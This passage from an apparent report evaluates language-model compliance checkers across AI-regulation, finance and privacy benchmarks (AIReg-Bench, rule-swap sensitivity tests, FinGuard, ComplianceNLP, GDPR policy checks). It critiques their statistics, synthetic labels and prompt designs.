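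Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 are different statistics, so the gap between them doesn't show that the model is more reliable than the lawyers. Gemini's score compares it with the median of three people, which smooths out one person's unusual strictness, while the experts' alpha compares the individuals with each other. Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer test on 60 excerpts, checking whether a model's scores were at least as close to the remaining annotators' scores as those of the annotator it would replace. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

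All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody seems to have published AIReg-Bench scores for the general models that replaced them. The nearest recent evidence comes from an easier kind of test. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested several assistants on expert-written questions about the AI Act, requiring them to cite the right provisions and hold up when challenged. The best systems scored around 90% and the worst about 30 points lower. The weaker systems sounded just as professional, so a user couldn't have identified them by tone.

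Newer models would probably agree with the experts more often, but the excerpts make a high score hard to interpret. In an August 2026 audit, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues trained a simple program on the words in AIReg-Bench's excerpts, without showing it the AI Act. Given one compliant and one non-compliant excerpt, the program would rank them correctly about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers attribute this to style, which suggests that GPT-4.1-mini wrote the non-compliant excerpts differently from the compliant ones.

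The word counter's result means that agreement with the experts on these excerpts can't show that a model applied the Act. It doesn't prove that Gemini relied on style, because the word counter learned the pattern from labeled examples and Gemini had none. When Marino and colleagues gave GPT-4o the article's number but not its text, its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654, which was still higher than o3 mini's kappa with the text. GPT-4o may have memorized the article in training, or it may have used the same cues as the word counter.

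### When violations are rare

Test sets usually contain far more violations than ordinary conversations do, and this changes what a checker's scores mean. Suppose that a chatbot produces 10,000 replies, of which 1% break the law. A checker catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful replies:

| | Violations | Lawful replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
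| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Its precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%, so more than five of every six flags are false alarms. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of replies that are violations, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of lawful replies that the checker wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In a test where half of the cases are violations, the same checker would have a precision of 95%. Its kappa would be 0.85 in that test but 0.25 on the chatbot's real replies.

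Better recall would help little, because even if the checker caught all 100 violations, its precision would rise only to 17%. To make half of the flags correct at the original recall, the developers would have to cut the share of lawful replies it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.9%.

Published guard models also become less precise when violations are rare. In the August audit, Sadhu and colleagues tested the policy-reading guard LPG on regulatory cases, about half of them violations. It caught 78.5% of the violations and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the other cases, so 92% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of replies broke the law, about 11% of its flags would be correct at those same rates.

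How much the 495 false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged reply. They matter little if each reply just gets a harmless notice, but a reviewer who needs two minutes for each would spend more than 16 hours on them.

### Changing the rule and keeping the case

In October 2026, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested whether verdicts depend on the rule. Let $V(d, R)$ be a model's verdict on case $d$ under rule $R$, and let $R'$ be a changed version of the rule. Their sensitivity score is the share of $n$ tests in which the verdict changes:

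$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,V(d_i, R_i) \neq V(d_i, R_i')\,\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. A score of 0 means changing the rule never changed the verdict.

The 3,946 cases came from 20 domains, including the GDPR, HIPAA, financial regulation, education and the policies of Reddit and GitHub. In nearly all domains, half of the cases were violations. Each model had to answer with a single word. The researchers changed each rule in up to three ways. They deleted it, replaced it with a common rule from another field of regulation, and, if it contained "must" or "shall", negated it by changing those words to "must not" and "shall not". Most of the platform policies contained neither word, so they couldn't be negated this way.

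Four of the five models were general-purpose. The fifth was Llama Guard 3, a guard model whose built-in harm categories the researchers replaced with the regulatory rule.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Changed after deletion | After swap | After negation | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% |
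| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Swapping in an unrelated rule changed only 8% to 12% of the general models' verdicts. A checker that applied the rule it was given would have changed far more, because about half of the cases were violations and the new rule should have cleared a large share of them. For example, a hospital that leaks patient records has broken HIPAA, but it hasn't broken a rule about electronic money. Qwen and Mistral were slightly more accurate with no rule at all.

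Llama Guard 3 failed differently. It labeled almost everything compliant, so its verdict rarely changed and was right about half the time. This result is weak evidence about guards built to read policies.

Sadhu and colleagues then looked at the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2% to 5% of the total. In these cases, swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the general models' verdicts and all 49 of Llama Guard 3's. The researchers conclude that models track the rule closely when the rule matters.

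That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The researchers picked these cases because removing the right rule had changed the verdict, and a swap also removes the right rule. They calculated that if the verdicts before and after the swap were unrelated, 67% to 72% would differ for the general models and 100% for Llama Guard 3. Only Llama-3.1-8B was clearly above that level. Negating the rule is more revealing because it keeps the rule's subject and reverses what it requires. In the cases that seemed to depend on the rule, negation changed only 33% to 52% of the general models' verdicts, although each model was tested on at most 53 cases.

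The researchers also examined a pattern of internal activity in the general models that separates compliant from non-compliant cases. Changing the rule moved this activity by only 13% to 23% of its usual size. The rule may have affected other activity, since they measured only one pattern at one layer of each model. Pushing the models' activity along this pattern didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

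### How much the case descriptions gave away

Low sensitivity is harmless if the cases are easy. A lawyer who reads that a hospital emailed patient files to a stranger doesn't need a copy of HIPAA to see the problem. The general models' accuracy of 88% to 92% without any rule suggests that most cases were this easy, so the test can't show whether those models would use the rule in cases that require it.

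The cases come from the dataset in *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which contains 12,985 rules drawn from 74 laws and policies, along with 106,009 cases. For each rule, the language model Grok 4.1 searched the web for eight to ten real incidents, summarized each one, and labeled it as violating or complying with the rule. The prompt specified neutral wording, but a model that has just read about a fine can easily make the conduct sound bad.

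The August audit suggests that it often did. Sadhu and colleagues derived a measure of positive and negative tone from movie reviews, and it separated the compliant cases from the violations almost as well as their own detector. A program that counted words did slightly better when the researchers removed the rule. The cases in these tests left out the section on the outcome, so the clues were in the description of the events.

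Human experts didn't check the labels. Three doctoral students in computational linguistics rated 2,220 pairs, but only for whether the rule was relevant to the case. The October paper says the labels come from enforcement records rather than a model's own judgment, but the prompt that Hu and colleagues print tells Grok to supply them.

Some of the printed examples are legally wrong. One lists the French company Mistral as violating California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, because of thin documentation for models it released in 2023 and 2024. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the passage quoted as the rule explains why the legislature acted and imposes no duty. Another example lists a border-surveillance project that ended in 2020 as complying with the AI Act, which didn't exist then. A checker that took dates into account would lose points on both.

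Model scores on the full dataset are also odd. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, had an average F1 of 88.6%, higher than the 85.6% for Grok 4.1, which had supplied the labels. The small model's higher score is unlikely to reflect better legal knowledge.

The standard prompt in the October paper also cut each rule off after 300 characters, or about two sentences. In one of the dataset's money laundering rules, the duty to tell a foreign agency that its information will be late comes in the last sentence, well past that limit, so the models' verdicts under this prompt couldn't depend on it. The researchers tested another prompt that contained the whole rule and made the model copy out the relevant clause first. This didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B became slightly worse on the cases the prompt was meant to help. The researchers didn't report how often verdicts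 changed under that prompt, so the effect of the cut-off is still unknown.

Sensitivity was higher on other material. Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict in 8.1% of tests on the OmniCompliance cases, 25.5% on two tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and 31.8% on ContractNLI, which asks whether a contract supports a claim. The LegalBench result is hard to interpret because the model's accuracy was 49.7%, no better than guessing. Its accuracy on ContractNLI was 78.6%, but the "rule" there is the claim itself. Deleting the claim removes the question, so it is surprising that only 31.8% of verdicts changed. A company can't assume that a sensitivity score from a paper holds for its own rules.

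### Cases that can't be solved without the rule

The August audit contains a better test, in which the answer cannot be worked out from the rule or the case alone. It has 200 sets, each with two rules and two cases. In one set, a bank has applied simplified checks to a dormant account holding $2,500. Rule A allows this for retail accounts below $1,000 and institutional accounts below $5,000, and Rule B swaps the two limits.

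| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each account appears once with each answer, so tone and word counts don't help a checker predict the answer. A checker gets credit only if all four verdicts in a set are right, which would happen in 6.25% of sets by random guessing.

Llama-3.1-8B, answering in one word, solved none of the sets. Llama Guard 3 and another fixed-category guard solved almost none, and LPG, which takes policies as input, solved 1%. When Llama-3.1-8B could reason step by step before answering, it solved 74% of a sample of 40 sets. That result comes from one prompt and a small sample, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

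This result partly answers the complaint that the models in the October paper were small and old. They were, and current models that reason before answering would surely do better on both tests. But many companies use small, fast checkers on live conversations, the kind that failed here. A company that switches from a reasoning model to a fast checker should repeat its changed-rule tests, even if both are equally accurate on its old test set.

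Sadhu and colleagues also gave LPG a list containing the broken rule and several irrelevant ones. It named the right rule in more than 90% of cases. When the researchers replaced that rule with the version that made the same conduct lawful, LPG still called 93% of the cases violations. Naming the right rule therefore doesn't show that the rule determined the verdict.

### A test plan

A company can avoid most of these problems by building its own tests. To test a checker that enforces SB 243, it should first have at least three lawyers judge each case separately, once from the statute alone and once using the company's recorded reading of it. The first round shows whether lawyers accept that reading, and the second provides the labels for testing whether the checker follows it. The company should publish the lawyers' raw agreement along with alpha, keep every individual answer, and score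 unanimous and split cases separately. If the lawyers split even when using the company's reading, the best verdict may be "unsure".

Next come pairs of cases that differ in one legally important fact and are otherwise worded the same. All of these concern a companion chatbot that has shown no reminder:

| Fact changed | Reminder overdue | Reminder not overdue |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The operator knows the user is 13 | The operator doesn't know the user's age |
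| Time | The conversation has lasted three hours and ten minutes | It has lasted two hours and 50 minutes |
| Date | December 31, 2026 | January 2, 2027 |
| Product | A general companion chatbot | A video-game bot that can discuss only the game |

The checker should get credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. Before using the set, the company should train a simple classifier on the word counts of half the pairs and test whether it can predict the labels of the rest. If it can, the writers have left clues to the labels in their wording.

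The changed-rule tests use the same cases. A tester can delete the reminder rule, replace it with an unrelated one, or change three hours to five. If a known minor has a four-hour conversation without a reminder, that breaks the real rule but not the five-hour version. The lawyers should write down the right verdict for every changed rule, because the score in the October paper counts any change of verdict, even to a wrong one. Some edits, such as renumbering the clause, should not change any verdict.

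The tester should compare the results of these tests with repeated runs of the same prompt. If 5% of verdicts change when the prompt is the same, a change in 6% of verdicts after deleting the rule is no evidence that the checker uses the rule. Five runs per case would give a rough estimate of how often verdicts change without any change to the prompt. The company should also repeat the whole set on a schedule, since a model's behavior can change without notice. It should try several wordings of the question too, because wording can change verdicts.

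The last set is a random sample of real conversations, so violations are as rare as they are in practice. It shows how many false alarms to expect, and 1,000 lawful replies are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about one and a half percentage points. It is much less useful for measuring recall. At a violation rate of 1%, a sample of 2,000 replies contains about 20 violations, and a checker that catches all 20 could still be missing as many as one in seven. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, the checker would have to catch all of about 300 violations, and finding that many at random would mean labeling about 30,000 replies. Most companies will have to estimate recall from the constructed pairs and from violations that users report, and say so when they publish the figure.

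## Results in finance

Tax forms and the rules for Chinese listed companies translate well into program code because they are full of numbers and deadlines. The financial rules that limit what a chatbot may tell a customer contain fewer of both, and whether a sentence breaks them often depends on which customer receives it.

### Financial rules about words

*Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study from the fund manager BlackRock, describes advice and recommendations under American rules as typically a personalized call to buy, sell or hold specific securities, based on the recipient's finances, goals and tolerance for risk. According to the study, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs investment advice, and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, governs recommendations.

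Rules on promotion apply even when a firm isn't addressing a particular person. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires communications to be "fair, clear, and not misleading" (quoted in ProFundCom's *The FCA Is Reassured By AI Usage*). Some promotions also need a risk warning, such as the prescribed text that British cryptoasset promotions must carry. Ordinary code can check that the text is there, but someone still has to judge whether the rest of the reply downplays the risk.

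Suppose a chatbot writes that the Alder Short Bond Fund, an invented product, has usually fallen less than long-dated funds when interest rates rose. The legal status of that sentence depends on the recipient:

| Recipient | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A student who asked how a bond's maturity affects its risk | Education |
| A retiree who has described her savings, said she can't afford losses, and asked whether to leave her long-dated fund | Probably a recommendation |
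| Visitors to the fund's sales page | Promotion, which must also be balanced about the fund's risks |

A checker that receives only the sentence has to give the same verdict in all three cases.

The rules for a chatbot's message also depend on how many people receive it. Plyler (2025) notes in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output can count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication. Under FINRA's Rule 2210, a written message that reaches at most 25 retail investors within 30 days is correspondence. If it reaches more, it is a retail communication, which a supervisor generally has to approve before use. The same stock answer could therefore change category when it reaches a 26th retail investor within 30 days.

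### A guard model trained on Chinese financial rules

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a guard model from 3,120 documents published by China's main financial regulators. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models they used. A large Qwen model first extracted prohibited behaviors and examples of violations from each document. A clustering program grouped similar items, and the model summarized each group as a category. Three senior financial experts then separated overlapping categories and added missing ones. The final list has 11 main categories, such as money laundering and consumer rights violations, and 35 subcategories.

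Only part of this list concerns a firm's own messages to customers. The closest subcategory is "misleading marketing", which the researchers define in one line as false promotion or hidden risks. The guard receives definitions like this one rather than the provisions behind them, so it doesn't get most of the provisions' conditions and exceptions.

To make training data, the Qwen model wrote questions that users trying to break each rule might ask, disguised some of them with business jargon or false context, and wrote a similar but lawful question to match each one. For instance, "How to fabricate financial statements" became a question about how to identify fabricated ones. Several models, including some with their safety training removed, answered the questions. Other Qwen models labeled the answers by majority vote.

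Dou and colleagues set aside 1,050 question-and-answer pairs for the FinGuard-Bench benchmark. Three financial experts checked the labels that the pipeline had already assigned, and the paper reports initial agreement of 86.9%. The experts revised 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs, which left 1,020. Those 138 pairs are 13.1% of the original set, so the agreement figure is apparently the share of pairs the experts left unchanged. As with CourtGuard's legal expert, seeing the machine's answer first makes agreement more likely, and the paper gives no kappa.

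The table shows F1 scores in percent for detecting violations in users' questions and in the models' replies. The first row shows the scores a program would get by flagging everything, calculated from the benchmark's published counts.

| Checker | Type | Questions | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | – | 84.4 | 47.2 |
| FinGuard | Trained on financial rules | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| FinGuard before self-play | Trained on financial rules | 84.1 | 84.7 |
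| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | General guard | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | General model | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General model | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | General model | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| PolyGuard | General guard | 52.5 | 46.1 |
| NemoGuard | General guard | 17.0 | 29.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | General guard | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | General model, FinGuard's starting point | 16.7 | 22.9 |
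| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | General guard | 11.2 | 19.4 |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on replies from 22.9 to 85.4, well above general models many times its size. The score on replies is the relevant one for output constraints, and 85.4 is strong because flagging every reply would score only 47.2.

The scores on questions are much less impressive than they look, because 73% of the questions are violations and flagging every question would beat every checker except the finished FinGuard. In the consumer rights category, which includes misleading marketing, FinGuard scored 88.8 on questions, while flagging everything would have scored 92.0. Its highest score was 96.3, for data security, and Dou and colleagues suggest that these violations are easier to detect because the rules are clear. But 95.5% of the questions in that category are violations, so flagging everything would have scored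 97.7.

The two rows for Qwen3Guard are the same model at different settings. The model can label a text "controversial", and the settings differ in whether that label counts as a violation. Changing the setting moved its score on replies from 19.4 to 73.5, a larger difference than the gap between FinGuard and GPT-5.1. A firm that tests a general guard at only one setting could easily mistake a badly configured guard for one that is useless for finance.

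*Self-play*, the last stage of FinGuard's training, has one model write a question that is meant to be lawful or unlawful and then classify it eight times. If $s$ is the share of correct classifications, the reward for writing the question is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(s-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $\sigma = 0.25$. A question that the model gets right half the time earns the full reward of 1, and one that it gets right seven times out of eight earns about 0.32. Training discards questions that it always gets right or always gets wrong. The model thus practices on questions near the limit of its ability. Self-play covered only questions, which explains why the score on replies barely moved.

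Dou and colleagues also used self-play to adapt FinGuard to ten policy documents from new sources. Three experts wrote 100 unlawful questions based on those documents, and F1 rose from 68.4 to 93.6. The test had no lawful questions, so precision was always perfect, and the scores correspond to catching 52 violations before adaptation and 88 after. Adaptation improved recall using the documents alone, but the test did not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged every question would have scored 100.

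The benchmark also defines unlawful replies narrowly. The experts' guidelines describe them as giving "actionable guidance, methods, or encouragement for financial violations". In one example, a user asks whether a hidden interface could pull clients' credit records without the usual approval, and the reply confirms that it could. Only about 30 of the 315 unlawful replies answered a harmless question. FinGuard-Bench therefore mostly measures whether a chatbot helps people break financial rules. A bank must also worry about a chatbot that oversells a fund to a customer who asked an innocent question, but there is little evidence about that risk.

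All the rules and conversations are Chinese, and nobody has tested FinGuard on American or British rules. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash are no longer current, and their successors would probably narrow FinGuard's lead. Dou and colleagues didn't test how sensitive FinGuard is to the rules.

### Advice that emerges over several turns

Li and colleagues tested whether language models detect when a conversation as a whole amounts to advice, even though each answer could pass as education. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot what an exchange-traded fund is, then how such funds are taxed, and then which kinds suit someone close to retirement.

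The researchers had no real conversations with expert labels, so they used GPT-4o to generate most of the data. They first listed how conversations vary, including the user's knowledge, the type of investment and how far the assistant pushes. For each combination they sampled, a model wrote a short scenario and then the dialogue. In *sequential* dialogues, the user's questions lead step by step to an explicit recommendation. In *contextual* dialogues, the advice is spread across turns that look harmless individually. Each type has 300 dialogues with advice and 300 without, half of them five turns long and half ten. About a sixth of the data came from a separate setup in which several models worked together to produce difficult cases.

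GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels. No lawyer or compliance officer did. The table gives the share of investment-advice dialogues that the detector caught with three kinds of prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | Sequential, short | Sequential, long | Contextual, short | Contextual, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Six random dialogues | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Six most similar dialogues | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

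Without examples, the detector missed more than half of the long contextual dialogues. Giving it six similar examples doubled its recall on those dialogues, an easy improvement for any firm that has suitable examples. But the paper reports only recall, so a detector that flagged every conversation would score 1.00 in every column. The researchers had dialogues without advice, so they could have reported false alarms as well.

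The labels are a bigger problem. In the paper's printed example of contextual advice, a user asks what to consider when buying high-yield bonds, how volatile markets affect them, and how to diversify. The user doesn't describe any savings, goals or tolerance for risk. The assistant mentions, in general terms, holding bonds from several sectors and choosing higher credit ratings and shorter maturities, but it doesn't name a security. Under the definition in the paper's introduction, a lawyer could reasonably call this education. Some of the detector's "misses" may therefore be correct, and the examples in the prompt may have led the detector to label advice as broadly as GPT-4o-mini does.

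The sequential example is much easier to defend. A user with low risk tolerance asks how to get the most from high-yield bonds, and the assistant replies that the company's own products are structured to do this.

Li and colleagues use the detector's uncertainty to decide which conversations people should review. If the detector gives probability $p$ to "advice", its entropy and margin are

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) \qquad M = |2p - 1|$$

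A probability of 0.60 gives high entropy (0.67) and a small margin (0.20). At 0.95, the entropy is 0.20 and the margin is 0.90. With only two possible answers, both measures rank conversations in the same order, so a firm needs only one of them. A reviewer checks the 10% of conversations with the most uncertain verdicts, and verdicts with a confidence above 0.9 become labels for later use without review. The experiment used simulated expert review.

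This saves reviewers' time only if the detector's confidence is low when it is wrong. Li and colleagues found that it often gave wrong verdicts with high confidence on contextual dialogues. Those mistakes reach a reviewer only if the firm also samples high-confidence verdicts at random, and some of them become training labels for the next version.

### Comparing regulations with a firm's policies

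Compliance staff also have to update a firm's internal policies when the law changes. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that compares those policies with new obligations from SEC rules, the EU's MiFID II rules on investment services, and the Basel III standards on bank capital. If a regulation required a bank to keep records of chatbot conversations and the bank's policy covered only emails, the system should report a partial gap.

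A small model extracts each obligation $o$, and the system compares it with every policy clause $p$:

$$a(o,p) = \text{sim}(o,p) \times f(o,p)$$

The first factor measures similarity of meaning. The second is a learned score for whether the two texts concern the same type of entity, since a regulation may use "credit institution" where the policy uses "bank". If the best match scores too low, a language model classifies the policy as compliant, partly deficient or missing the duty.

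The ComplianceNLP study, unlike the BlackRock study, used experts and real documents. Three compliance experts annotated 1,847 regulatory sentences, with an inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.84. The main test consists of 423 obligation-policy pairs from one financial institution, with a kappa of 0.81. ComplianceNLP's F1 was 87.7%, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4o given the same retrieved passages. When ComplianceNLP had to extract the obligations itself, its F1 fell to 83.4%.

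At its standard threshold, the system missed 17 of the 85 policies that lacked a duty entirely. The most common cause was that the regulation only implied the duty, followed by chains of three or more cross-references and national variations. Guo and colleagues report that a lower threshold raised recall for such gaps from 80% to 91%. That result is doubtful because, as they describe the method, a lower threshold should flag fewer gaps. The precision and recall they publish for this setting also imply about 480 verdicts on 423 pairs, which is impossible if each pair received one verdict.

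The trial at the institution is better evidence. From October 2025 to January 2026, the system processed 9,847 regulatory updates while analysts continued their usual work. It flagged 1,243 possible gaps, of which analysts confirmed 1,127 (90.7%). It missed 47 gaps that the manual process caught and found 24 that the manual process missed. Leaving out any gaps that both missed, which can't be counted, the analysts missed about half as many as the system did, so the system works better as a check on analysts' work than as a replacement for it.

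Analysts' time per update fell from 47 minutes to 15, although the total monthly cost rose by 7% because people still reviewed everything. Early in the trial, 34% of analysts accepted the system's results without checking them. Weekly exercises and a display of confidence scores reduced this to 12%. Guo and colleagues plan to reduce human review to save money, but the trial provides no evidence of how the system would perform with less review.

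Even a perfect result would apply only to documents, not to a chatbot's replies. A bank's chatbot can make unsuitable recommendations every day even if the bank has a flawless policy against them.

### What regulators have said and tested

American regulators apply their existing communication rules to AI. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) added a section on generative AI, and Plyler's summary advises firms to test their tools regularly, monitor prompts and outputs, and keep records of what chatbots write. The next edition appeared in December 2026. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have now reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA warns that AI agents can be hard to audit and suggests that firms log agents' activity in detail, limit their access to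 systems and make clear who has the authority to shut them down.

*The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance. Many still seem to be waiting. Shaw (2026) writes in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight.

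Financial Institutions News (2025) describes two FCA pilots that used GPT models to write guidance but not to check it. The models simplified definitions of financial terms for different reading ages and answered questions about cash savings, with a traditional FAQ page for comparison. The FCA concluded that the models had strong potential to make information easier to read, but that checking their output takes human judgment as well as automation.

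In October 2026 the FCA urged AI providers to make clear the limits of chatbots' financial guidance, and it plans to test how firms use the technology (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). It is also considering whether it should oversee general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Scottish Legal News, *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*). None of these regulators seems to have published accuracy figures for an AI system that reviews financial communications, so a firm has no official score to compare its checker with.

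Human review is also an imperfect standard. In May 2026 the FCA published a review of ten firms that approve promotions for businesses the FCA doesn't authorize. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review of financial promotion approvers* (2026) reports that some firms approved adverts with unsubstantiated claims, let retail investors see promotions meant for professionals, or relied on other companies' templates instead of doing proper checks.

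### Missing facts, broad principles and better test data

A financial checker, like one for HIPAA, needs facts from the firm's own records, because a promotion with acceptable wording can still break the rules if it reaches the wrong investors. When those facts are numbers, code can enforce the rules. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) checks model-written portfolios against numerical limits and repairs them by optimization. If a client may hold at most 40% in shares and the model proposes 70% shares and 30% bonds, the nearest permitted portfolio is 40% shares and 60% bonds. The repair is exact, but it depends on the client's file being accurate. A retiree whose file still describes her as a high earner with 20 years to invest would get a portfolio that passes the check but doesn't suit her.

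The facts may also concern the firm. *EADC* (2026), a compliance benchmark, gives the example of an AI "financial assistant" that breaks rules against replacing certified human advisers. The assistant's replies don't show whether a certified adviser is involved.

More data doesn't settle what "fair, clear and not misleading" means. A reply might truthfully report that a fund gained 12% last year but omit that it lost money in each of the four years before. A checker with access to the fund's history could find the omission, but someone has to decide which omissions mislead, and for which readers. A firm can write rules for common cases, such as always showing five years of returns, and record them as its interpretation of the principle. A reply can follow all of these rules and still mislead in a way nobody foresaw. FinGuard's one-line definition of misleading marketing leaves this judgment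 to the model, and the benchmark contains only about 30 pairs on the subject.

A further weakness is that models wrote nearly all the conversations in the data behind FinGuard and *Between the Lines*. Unlike the invented customers, who ask clear questions and state their intentions, real customers change the subject, mention a divorce in passing, and come back a week later. Scores on synthetic conversations may overstate or understate performance on real ones, and no study here compares the two.

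Many firms already have better test material, because brokers must keep records of their communications and supervisors have approved or rejected many of them. A firm could have compliance officers relabel a sample of these messages without seeing the original decisions, then score its checker against the new labels. Relabeling matters because some past approvals were mistakes, as the FCA's review found.

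Some past decisions also rest on outdated rules. The SEC has approved changes to Rule 2210 that will soon let brokers share targeted returns, according to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026). A message that a supervisor rightly rejected in 2025 for containing a targeted return might be lawful once the change takes effect. The rules for brokers and investment advisers will still differ, so a firm that is both needs to record when it sent each message and whether it was acting as a broker or an adviser.

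## Results in privacy law and healthcare

A language model can usually tell whether a company's privacy policy contains the statements that the law requires. It is much less reliable at judging whether a specific disclosure of personal data is lawful, mostly because the text it checks often lacks the necessary facts. A privacy policy contains nearly everything needed to check it for completeness, but whether a hospital may send out a test result depends on who will receive it and why, which the result itself seldom states.

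### Checking a privacy policy for required statements

Article 13 of the GDPR lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data, such as who it is, why it wants the data and how long it will keep the data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with older tools that researchers had built to check privacy policies against such requirements. One of them, AutoCompliance (2021), is a classifier trained on labeled sentences to recognize which wording satisfies which requirement.

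Aryal and colleagues tested the models on the privacy policies of ten popular Android apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and ChatGPT, and made the gold labels themselves. They gave each model a short prompt that only described the task and a detailed one that added definitions and legal requirements.

| Checker | F1, Article 13 | F1, Articles 13 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Older tool (AutoCompliance, PolicyChecker) | 48% | 69% |
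| GPT-5.2, short prompt | 94% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short prompt | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 90% | 90% |

The Article 13 results all fit a test of 100 judgments, presumably ten requirements in each of ten policies, with 25 positive cases. On that reading, GPT-5.2 with the short prompt found all 25 and raised three false alarms, while AutoCompliance found 10 and raised seven. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But the two-point difference between GPT-5.2's prompts reflects a single judgment, and a model that finds all 25 cases could still miss as many as one in nine in a larger sample.

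The last column covers a harder check based on Article 14, which applies when a company gets data from someone other than the person concerned. PolicyChecker (2023) also separates duties that always apply from those that depend on circumstances, such as naming the recipients if the company shares data. GPT-5.2 with the short prompt did worse than the old tool on this check, but adding the definitions raised its F1 by 29 points. A prompt that works for a simple checklist may therefore fail once the requirements have conditions.

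The models did badly when Aryal and colleagues asked them to find contradictions within a policy. At best, 26% of the contradictions a model reported were real. The researchers confirmed 18 different contradictions across all the models and prompts, and 15 of these were each found by only one setup. In one, TikTok denies sharing personal data for a kind of targeted advertising, but a long sentence elsewhere in its policy says it shares data with business partners for purposes including advertising. The document contained every fact the models needed to do well, but they also had to compare statements that were far apart and decide what counts as a contradiction.

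A complete policy can also be untrue. If an app sends location data to an advertiser that its policy doesn't mention, checking the policy alone won't reveal this.

### Marking the exact words

Scores can fall quickly when the task gets more precise, as an older study shows. *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* (Cory, Raschke and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on marking the exact words that satisfied each of 21 requirements from Articles 13 and 14. The gold labels cover 200 Android app policies and contain 25,260 marked phrases. For each passage, two experts from a team of six independently corrected a model's draft labels, and a jury settled their disagreements. As with FinGuard's experts, seeing the model's labels first may have swayed them.

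To decide whether a model had found a phrase, the researchers averaged two measures of similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{J + \cos\theta}{2}$$

Here $J$ is the number of words the two phrases share, divided by the number of distinct words across both phrases, and $\cos\theta$ measures how close they are in meaning. If the experts marked "your e-mail address" and the model marked "e-mail address", $J$ is 2/3. The phrase counted as found if the average was above a set threshold.

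GPT-4o, the best of the eight, had these F1 scores after a second pass in which it reviewed its own work:

| What the phrase states | F1 |
|---|---|
| How to contact the company | 0.86 |
| The company's name | 0.80 |
| Categories of data | 0.73 |
| Purpose of processing | 0.49 |
| How long the company keeps the data | 0.39 |
| Legal basis | 0.37 |
| The company's legitimate interests | 0.30 |
| How to contact the data protection officer | 0.26 |

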